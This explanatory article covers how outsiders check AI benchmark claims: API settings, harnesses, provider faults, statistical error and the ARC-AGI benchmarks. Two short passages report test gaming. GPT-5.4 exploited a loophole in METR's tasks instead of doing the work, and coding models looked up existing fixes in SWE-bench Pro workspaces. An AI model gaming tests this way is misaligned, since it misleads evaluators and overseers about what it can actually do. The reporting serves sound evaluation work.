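# Independent verification of AI capability claims through API access and public benchmarks such as ARC-AGI

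## What does it mean to verify an AI capability claim independently?

Independent verification of an AI capability claim means that someone other than the developer checks whether an AI system can do what the developer says it can. Developers usually support their claims with test scores, and anyone who can pay for access to a model can run a similar test on it. The practice is new and has few settled rules. Two careful testers can get different scores, and even a correct score may not support the claim it was published with.

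People outside the field make decisions based on benchmark scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. Researchers cite scores as evidence of progress, and governments use them to set rules and decide spending. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, argues that high-stakes decisions on regulation, funding and deployment already rest on questionable readings of benchmark results. Developers have a commercial interest in the results and choose which ones to release. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that without well-designed evaluations, governments may rely on incomplete or selectively reported information.

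### Models, APIs, benchmarks and harnesses

A model is a program that has learned from a large body of data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Many developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), an online channel that lets a tester's program send text and get the model's reply without the tester ever seeing the model itself.

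A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. For example, GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified consists of repairs to real software.

The harness, which some sources call a scaffold, is the software that sets a model's prompt, tools and memory during a test. It matters most on long tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a developer's advice to outside testers, describes how a model may finish a multi-step task in a harness that preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler one.

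Many current models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, reports in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that higher effort generally improves scores but costs more. This trade-off varies by subject and can be especially strong in advanced mathematics.

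### One claim taken apart

Take an invented claim: "Model X scores 80% on test Y." It looks complete, but nobody could repeat the test from it.

The model name in a capability claim may cover a series of versions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding about one version needs fresh review once the developer deploys an updated one. The benchmark name can also be imprecise. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to results from one testing company, Artificial Analysis. The score was the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a subset called MATH-500.

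A model's score can also depend on test settings such as the prompt, the harness, the tools and the reasoning effort. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a part of GPQA. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results, tested the model 16 times and got a mean of 55%, give or take three points. Epoch AI believes that different settings explain the gap, but it could not find out which ones because testers often do not report their prompt or their temperature (a setting for how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words).

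A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. If a tester allows *k* attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, a model whose attempts each succeed independently with probability *p* has an expected score of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 55% of the time would therefore score about 80% with two attempts (1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.80), roughly the same as a model that succeeds 80% of the time and gets one attempt. With four attempts, a 33% success rate is enough to reach that score. The effect is usually smaller in practice because real tasks differ in difficulty, but a reader still needs to know *k* to correct for it.

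Cost matters because more computing often raises a model's score. In tests of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A score from such a test measures what the model can do at that budget, and the model may do better with a larger one.

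With the details filled in, the invented claim might read: "Model X, in its 3 March version, at high reasoning effort and in the developer's own harness with a code tool, solved 80 of the 100 public tasks in test Y, with one attempt at each and an average cost of $4 a task." Published results seldom include this much detail. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings needed for even a minimal rerun. This check is strict, since one missing setting is enough to fail it. A comparison of 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had published results is more telling. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

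### Five questions about independence

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and report their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. Evaluators also need the means to run and repeat their tests, and to continue their work over time. Few outside testers of commercial models would fully meet this definition, because a tester who works through an API depends on the provider for every answer.

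A score can be more or less independent, depending on who wrote the test, who ran it, who chose the settings, who paid, and who decided what to publish. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the companies that build the most advanced models currently largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, and what the public gets to see.

Three hypothetical cases show how the answers can vary. Model X's developer reports its 80% score on test Y in a table on launch day. A university group then buys API access and reruns test Y, whose tasks are online. Later, a nonprofit tests Model X on similar tasks that it wrote and has never published.

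| | Developer's launch table | University group reruns the public test | Nonprofit runs hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the test? | Outside academics, but the developer picked it from many | The same academics | The nonprofit |
| Who ran it? | The developer | The university group, through the API | The nonprofit, through the API |
| Who chose the settings? | The developer | The university group, within what the API allows | The nonprofit, perhaps on the developer's advice |
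| Who paid? | The developer | A research grant | Donors, who may include AI developers |
| Who decided what to publish? | The developer | The university group | The nonprofit, perhaps under an agreement on timing |

A launch table may be accurate but selective. A developer that ran twenty benchmarks can publish only the eight best results, and readers have no way of knowing about the other twelve.

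The university group's check is mostly independent of the developer, but it uses the same test. If test Y was online while the developer was gathering training data, the model may have learned some of the answers. Testers call this contamination, and rerunning the test will reproduce the inflated score. Epoch AI's own benchmark runs are a real example of a check like the university group's. Philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of Epoch AI's work, and commissions pay for some of it. For most of the benchmarks it runs, Epoch AI publishes logs that let anyone read the model's answers and see how each one was scored.

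Hidden tasks make contamination much less likely, but outsiders cannot see the questions, so they have to trust the nonprofit that the tasks are fair and the scoring is correct. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tests models in roughly this way. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, sponsors get no influence over what it tests or when it publishes. That may reassure readers, but the foundation's funding is still only partly independent, because its donors include AI labs.

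Even outsiders who work together can have very different amounts of control. In a 2025 joint exercise of government AI institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. They also studied twelve African evaluation projects, where teams that designed a test without controlling the computers, funding or model access behind it had at most partial independence.

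### Rerunning, replicating and questioning the claim

People use "verify" to mean at least three things. The simplest is a rerun with the same tasks, the same scoring rule and, as far as anyone can reconstruct them, the same settings. A rerun can expose a mistake, an undisclosed setting or a made-up number. On GPQA, Epoch AI found most developers' figures close to its own. But most published scores have no second result to compare them with. Reuel and colleagues found results from only one party for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. Even where Epoch AI or Artificial Analysis has done a rerun, people most often cite other numbers, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong.

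An outsider may also review the developer's testing instead of repeating it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls this a confirmatory assessment and distinguishes it from work that uses independent methods.

Replication, which is more demanding, requires the tester to write or obtain new tasks of the same kind and check whether the score holds up. In a February 2026 report on the statistics of benchmarks, NIST used results from 22 models to show how evaluators can estimate "generalized accuracy", meaning accuracy on the wider family of questions from which a benchmark's questions come. This can differ from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, and ExecutiveGov noted in its account of the report that the two need different calculations.

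Suppose the 100 tasks in test Y from the invented claim are a random draw from a much larger family. The score of 80% then has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points. If a tester drew 100 fresh tasks and the model scored 74%, the six-point drop could easily be chance, because it is about one standard error of the difference between two such scores. A score of 60% would be a drop of more than three standard errors, and chance would be a poor explanation. Either the new tasks are harder, or the model had already been exposed to the old ones. The tester could investigate which by giving both sets to people or models that cannot have been exposed to either.

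NIST has started to offer tests of this sort. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, launched in July 2026, that uses test data models haven't seen before and begins with models that handle both images and text.

A score can hold up in a rerun and a replication without justifying the claim in a company's press release. Stanford HAI proposes that policymakers ask what the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. HAI's main example is GPQA, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer such questions, but companies have used these scores to support much broader claims about reasoning.

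This is a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Mathematical reasoning can't be measured directly, as height can, so the evidence has to be indirect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests checking how scores correlate. If models' scores on one mathematics benchmark track their scores on another no better than they track scores on history trivia, the two benchmarks probably measure some general skill at benchmarks and nothing specifically mathematical. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that even a perfectly repeatable benchmark can cover too little of the ability in question.

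Sometimes the mismatch is discovered only when someone reads what the model did. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, and an outsider who only reran the scoring script would have confirmed it. OpenAI reports that human reviewers then found that the model had exploited a loophole in the test instead of doing the work in some of the successful runs. Without those runs, the estimate dropped to about 6 hours.

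### What access the tester has

An outsider's access to a model partly determines which of these jobs they can do. Open weights, meaning model parameters anyone can download and run, give testers the most freedom. They can keep their questions on their own machines and repeat the test years later. However, they can also install the model incorrectly and test a degraded copy, a risk that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns about.

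Access to a model before its release lets outsiders find problems while the developer can still act on them. Outsiders get this access only if the developer agrees or a law requires it, and they may face tight deadlines and limits on what they can publish.

Anyone who accepts the provider's terms and pays for access can use a public API to test a model that customers are already using. But the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and every prompt passes through the provider's servers.

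## How does an outside evaluator test a model through an API?

An outside evaluator's program sends each question to the provider's servers, collects the replies, marks them and calculates the percentage correct. GPQA Diamond has only 198 multiple-choice questions, so a small team can run it without special equipment. But every step involves choices that can change the score, and the provider makes some of them. In a study of why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI examined the process from the prompt to the provider's hardware and found that the biggest effects came from the harness, on long tasks, and from the company that serves the model.

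### Choosing the endpoint and the version

An endpoint is the address where the tester's program sends requests, and one developer may offer several. OpenAI, for example, has an older interface called Chat Completions, which most other providers have copied, and a newer one called Responses. A tester who uses Chat Completions for every model saves a lot of programming but may get lower scores. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from switching to Responses. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated customer.

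The tester also has to name a model, and the name may be an alias. A request for "gpt-5.6" goes to gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's migration guide. Anthropic's older models have dated names such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, plus a short alias that points to the latest dated version. Names since the 4.6 generation have no date, but each refers to a single fixed version and is not an alias, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*.

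A fixed version can still behave differently from one month to the next. Anthropic keeps the weights constant but may change the software around them, including the safety classifiers and the code that picks each word, and it acknowledges that this occasionally makes minor differences to the output. Testers should therefore record the date of a run as well as the model's full name. (Finding out whether a provider really serves the model it names is a harder problem.)

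A score from an API may not carry over to the chatbot that most people use. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the API and the chat website, within seconds of each other. Across nine benchmarks, API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions and varying the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. The researchers could not confirm that the API and the website used exactly the same model, so the cause remains unknown.

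### Writing the prompt

The questions and answer options in GPQA Diamond are fixed, but the tester chooses the instructions around them. Epoch AI compared four widely used software libraries that run the test and found that no two ran it the same way.

| Library | Default temperature | System message (standing instructions sent before the question) | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | 0.0 | None | Step-by-step thinking |
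| OpenAI's simple-evals | 0.5 | Depends on the model | Step-by-step thinking, then a last line in a set format |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 1.0 | None | The letter of the answer |
| Groq's openbench | 0.5 | One generic sentence | A last line in a set format |

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at high reasoning effort. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, this difference was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied by about as much. The test could easily have missed a true effect of a few points. Epoch AI thinks prompts now matter little for reasoning models on simple tests like this one, though they mattered more for older models.

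Some testers tune the prompt until the model does its best. This is legitimate if the goal is to find out what a model can do, but the tester must not tune on the questions that produce the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. On GPQA Diamond, this would leave only 40 to 59 questions for the result and roughly double the standard error. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and they suit large benchmarks better than small ones.

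### Temperature, effort and the token limit

Many testers set the temperature to zero, hoping the model will give the same answer every time. It often doesn't, because providers process many customers' requests in batches and the make-up of a batch can affect the result.

Setting the temperature to zero can make a benchmark score less precise, even when it makes the model's answers repeatable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run stays the same. A tester who averages several runs, however,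 ends up with more variance than at the original temperature, because averaging reduces only the variance within questions.

Some current models no longer let testers choose the temperature. Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's migration guide, so a library that sends 0.0 will fail until someone changes it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, the same setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7 and produces no error, so a tester could unknowingly report a temperature of 0 that was never applied.

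Reasoning effort usually matters more. Claude Opus 5 has five levels and defaults to "high", while GPT-5.6 has six, starting with "none". The labels do not mean the same thing across developers, or even across versions from one developer. Anthropic changed how many tokens each level uses between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so running both at "high" does not compare them at equal effort.

The token limit caps the length of a reply. On Claude Opus 5, it covers both the hidden thinking and the visible answer. If the limit is too low, the model may run out of tokens before it answers, and the scoring program will mark the question wrong. Anthropic advises starting at 64,000 tokens for the two highest effort levels.

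### Sending the requests

A careful tester starts with a few questions, reads the replies in full, and runs the whole set only when everything works. The tester sends each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond 16 times on most models, for a total of 3,168 requests. The cost depends mainly on how many thinking tokens the model generates. Claude Opus 5 costs $25 per million output tokens, and hidden thinking counts as output. If a model at that price used 10,000 output tokens per question, the 16 runs would cost about $800. Few academics would object to paying that for one model, but comparing twenty models at three effort levels would cost nearly $50,000.

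Some requests will fail because the provider is overloaded, the connection drops or the tester has exceeded the rate limit, which is the number of requests a customer may send in a given time. The tester needs a rule for how many times to retry them. For its study of providers, Epoch AI retried up to three times and then counted the question as wrong. For the scores on its public website, it retries until no errors remain, except in extreme cases. Counting failed requests as wrong measures the service a customer would get, while retrying until they succeed comes closer to measuring the model. If 5% of requests never succeed and are counted as wrong, a model that would have scored 80% gets 76%. Under either rule, the program should retry only after technical failures, because retrying wrong answers gives the model extra attempts.

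Evaluators need a separate rule for refusals. Claude Opus 5 has safety classifiers that block some cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic offers a setting that automatically sends refused requests to another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. If a tester leaves this setting on, the score may include answers from both models.

### Scoring, logging and publishing

For multiple-choice tests, a short program searches each reply for the letter of the answer. Epoch AI gives no points if the letter is not in the format the prompt asked for, so Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing. These scores measure how well the models follow formatting instructions more than their knowledge of science.

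Evaluators can be more forgiving by having a second model read any reply that the program can't interpret. Wang and colleagues did this, then checked 1,280 results by hand, concentrating on the lowest-scoring runs, where mistakes were most likely. The human readers agreed with the automatic result 98.7% of the time. For open-ended questions, the second model may have to judge whether an answer is right, and the choice of model can then noticeably affect the score. Coding benchmarks avoid this problem by running the model's code against software tests.

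The tester should keep every prompt and reply, along with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the testing code. The tester should also record token counts and costs, since they can change how a result looks. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 came first with 97.0% at $1.29 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came second with 96.4% at $0.10. Claude Opus 5 solved three more tasks out of 500, at about thirteen times the cost per task.

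Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is a good example of a published configuration. It describes the prompt, the tools, the token limits and the sealed workspace in which the model's code runs, and it lists changes by date. It also discloses that Epoch AI uses only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. Leaving them out would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard by 0.1 points, although in the worst case the effect could reach 3.2 points. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, raised the token limits and retested the main models, whose scores rose significantly. A comparison of Epoch AI's January and March scores would therefore have shown progress that came partly from its own software.

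### How much the harness matters

In a test like GPQA Diamond, the harness does little more than pass on a question, but in a coding task it affects every step. Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which reproduces the charts, gives these differences in percentage points, with scores between roughly 55% and 72%.

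Those were 2025 models. The top models now score above 95% on SWE-bench Verified in a plain harness, so it can no longer show gaps of this size among them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because of contamination. Harness effects also appear on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark's harder successor. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, tested models on its 731 public tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in a basic harness with only a command line and 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, rose from 37.4% to 52.1%.

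The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. In CAIS's tests with the basic harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, about six points ahead of GPT-5.4. In the developers' published figures, GPT-5.4 leads 57.7% to 53.4%. Both comparisons are valid. A common harness treats the models alike but may suit one better than another, while each developer's preferred harness is closer to what its customers will use. The same disagreement underlies a dispute over ARC-AGI-3 scores.

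The harness and its workspace can also let a model cheat. People have already fixed the bugs in these coding tasks, and the fixes may still be in the project's saved history or on the web. CAIS caught models looking them up, so it hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the projects. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench before a developer noticed that its workspace contained the fixes.

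### Faults at the provider

Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model, and their customers should all get the same answers apart from random variation. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond, four times each, changing only the provider. Scores differed for every model. The worst case was GLM-4.6, which scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder.

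Much of the gap was unrelated to the model's knowledge. Some providers kept returning rate-limit errors, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers after three retries, so part of the gap reflects that strict rule. Others returned empty or incomplete replies. Several cut answers off at a lower token limit than they advertised. For some GPQA Diamond questions, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens, and Epoch AI had to drop the few providers that did not allow that many. Occasionally, a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

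When requests for gpt-oss went through OpenRouter to Amazon's Bedrock service, the reasoning effort setting was lost, so the model performed equally well at low, medium and high. A tester who used only one level could not have noticed this from the replies. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its standard effort setting on some closed models, Claude 4.6 and newer. Testers can check for this problem by sending a few questions at the lowest and highest levels and comparing the token counts. If the counts are about the same, the setting probably isn't getting through.

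Providers had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with established models such as Qwen3. They usually fix such bugs within weeks or months, but outside testers want to publish while a model is still news, so they tend to test it when the service is least reliable.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, investigated after receiving many reports of odd benchmark scores. Many came from users who had set the temperature and a related setting incorrectly, so Moonshot locked both settings on its own API. It then found widespread differences between its own service and those of other companies that host Kimi models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the tests Moonshot released for checking these providers. One test uses competition mathematics because the answers are very long, and some faults do not appear in short ones. The full set takes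 about 15 hours on two servers with eight AI chips each.

All of these checks need a reference score, which normally comes from the developer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to compare their first results with the developer's and investigate any large discrepancy. It suggests using the exploratory questions for this. But with five questions and a true score of 80%, the standard error is 18 percentage points, so the comparison would reveal only a large fault. It can also introduce bias, because a tester whose score is too low will look for a bug and fix it, while one whose score matches the developer's will probably stop looking, even if two errors happen to cancel out. Agreement between the two scores is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it seems.

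### The machine that runs the code

Scores on coding tests also vary with the tester's setup. The model's code runs in a container, a sealed workspace with a set amount of memory and processing power. When Anthropic ran the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark, its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks crashed for reasons mostly unrelated to the model. Anthropic traced the mismatch to memory. Its system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

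Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran the benchmark at six resource levels, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Between the strict limit and three times that amount, crashes fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score barely moved because the model would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Beyond that point, crashes fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost four because the extra memory was now helping the model solve problems. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard tools, which works on a big machine but crashes a small one, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

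Scores rose by six points in total from the strictest setting to the loosest. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic also has the impression that scores vary with the time of day because traffic slows the API, but it has not measured this. It recommends scepticism about leads of under three points on such benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. This advice rests mainly on tests of Anthropic's own models, though less rigorous tests of other models showed similar trends.

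### How chance affects a score

Even with a perfect set-up, a score depends partly on luck, because the benchmark's tasks are only a sample. If a model has probability *p* of solving a randomly chosen task, the result on one task is either 1 or 0, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

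If a model solves 70% of 120 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 120) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points. By convention, testers report a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which here is about 62% to 78%. A range calculated this way would contain the true value in about 95% of such tests.

When testers compare two models, chance affects both scores. If they measured the models separately, the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(4.2² + 4.2²) ≈ 5.9 points. The scores must then differ by 1.96 × 5.9, or roughly 12 points, for chance to be an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. Many of the leads that companies advertise are far smaller. For the gpt-oss scores between 74% and 80% on 198 questions, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 8 points, so a 6-point gap is too small to meet it.

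Repeating a test averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the randomness in which questions were chosen. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Four runs then halve the variance of the score, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it. A common mistake is to count repeated answers as if they were new questions. Epoch AI's 16 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond produced 3,168 answers. Counting each as a new question would give a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, but Epoch AI reported 3 points.

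#### Comparing models task by task

An evaluator who gives two models the same test can measure the difference between them more precisely by comparing their results on each task. Most tasks that are hard for one model are hard for the other, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out in the comparison.

Suppose model A solves 84 of 120 tasks (70%) and model B solves 95 (79%). Judged from the totals alone, the 9-point gap would need to be about 11 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Now suppose the task-by-task results show that both models solved 79 tasks and neither solved 20. Of the remaining 21 tasks, B alone solved 16 and A alone solved 5. The standard error of the difference is then √(21/120 − (11/120)²) / √120 ≈ 0.037, which lowers the threshold to about 7 points and makes B's lead significant.

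Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference in a task-by-task comparison is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models near 70% on 120 tasks, the gap needed to distinguish them falls from 12 points to about 8 with task-by-task comparison. Averaging over repeated runs can lower it further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a tester with one run of each model and only the total scores needs an 11-point gap to distinguish two models near 50%. Task-by-task comparison reduces this to 8 points, and adding repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

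Outsiders can make this comparison only if testers publish the result for each task, not just leaderboard totals. Even with good methods, small benchmarks can miss real gaps between models. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, the smallest gap that a test of 198 questions with one answer each has an 80% chance of detecting is 13.2 points. With ten answers to each question, that falls to 7.5 points. A benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point gap as reliably.

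#### Tasks that come in groups

The formula for the standard error assumes that tasks are independent, and often they are not. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. If the 120 tasks were 12 groups of ten, and the model got either all or none of the tasks in each group right, the test would be only as informative as 12 independent tasks, and the standard error would be 13 points instead of 4.2.

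Real benchmarks fall in between. Miller recalculated the error for Anthropic models on three of them. The error on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, was almost twice the naive figure. It was three times the naive figure on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and only a tenth larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

Leaderboards compare many models at once, which makes a false alarm more likely. Six models make 15 pairs. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, ran six open models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking hold up only if the tester compares the models question by question and corrects for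 the number of comparisons.

Published error bars are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical testing set-ups are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the model that scored 70% on 120 tasks, its real standard error would be 7 to 10.5 points.

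## What does ARC-AGI test, and what does a high score show?

ARC-AGI is a series of three benchmarks that test whether a system can work out the rules of a problem it has not seen before. The first two use puzzles on coloured grids, and the third uses small video games without instructions. The series is based on a definition of intelligence, and people who debate what its scores mean usually return to that definition.

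### Intelligence as efficient learning

In a 2019 paper, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can increase it by adding training data or built-in knowledge. A program can become superhuman at Go this way and still be unable to learn a simple card game. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this measure, a system that masters a new game after ten rounds is more intelligent than one that needs ten million, provided that both started with the same knowledge.

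A test built on this idea needs tasks that the taker could not have prepared for. It also has to limit the knowledge that the tasks require, or takers who know more would score higher. Chollet's puzzles therefore rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple counting, symmetry, and the difference between inside and outside. They require no language or facts about the world.

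*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. A test of efficient learning is still useful on that weaker view.

### A small grid puzzle

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 usually shows two to five pairs of grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with up to ten colours. A model normally receives them as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour.

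One of the simplest puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, use as an illustration, has 3×3 grids with one grey cell in each row. A puzzle of that kind might look like this, with 0 for black, 2 for red, 3 for green, 4 for yellow and 5 for grey:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
0 0 5  →  3 3 3      5 0 0  →  2 2 2      0 5 0  →  ?
0 5 0  →  4 4 4      5 0 0  →  2 2 2      5 0 0  →  ?
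5 0 0  →  2 2 2      0 0 5  →  3 3 3      0 0 5  →  ?
```

The position of the grey cell determines the colour of its whole row: red for left, yellow for middle and green for right. The answer is therefore a yellow row, a red row and a green row.

Example 1 also fits a simpler rule, "colour the rows green, yellow and red from top to bottom", which Example 2 rules out. But no set of examples can rule out every alternative, so the test-taker has to prefer simple rules to contrived ones, as most people do without thinking.

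A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is correct, so a test-taker who gets eight of the nine cells in a 3×3 grid right scores the same as one who submits a blank grid. Testers usually allow two attempts and accept the puzzle if either is correct, so someone torn between two rules can try both. Random guessing doesn't help, because there are a billion ways to fill a 3×3 grid with ten colours.

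### Harder puzzles, tested on people

ARC-AGI-1 was easier to solve by brute force than Chollet had intended. In a 2020 competition, the best program solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, and all the teams' programs together solved 49%. Most of the successful programs searched through huge numbers of possible rules until one fitted. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) concluded that nearly half of the hidden puzzles might reward computing power more than reasoning. The puzzles were also too easy to distinguish able people from very able ones, since two early testers had scored 97% and 98%.

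ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. In one puzzle, the taker has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the matching hole. In another, each object's position depends on that of the previous one, so the taker has to work them out in order. A third includes a key made of coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes, and the taker has to give each shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

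The designers tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who received $115–150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each correct task. Participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids. They succeeded in 62% of those attempts, and the median successful attempt took 2.2 minutes. Neither occupation nor experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles clearly predicted who did well. A puzzle remained eligible only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts.

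The foundation describes ARC-AGI-2 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. It does not mean that people score 100%. Averaged by task, 75% of attempts at the selected puzzles succeeded. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post, reports no known case of a person solving all 120 puzzles in the set that the foundation uses to rank commercial models, and expresses doubt that anyone could.

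### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with 135 turn-based games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

Players get no explanation of the controls or the goal. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and add only how to reply. The player has to experiment to learn what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to achieve it. For example, the game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to discover that the patrols matter.

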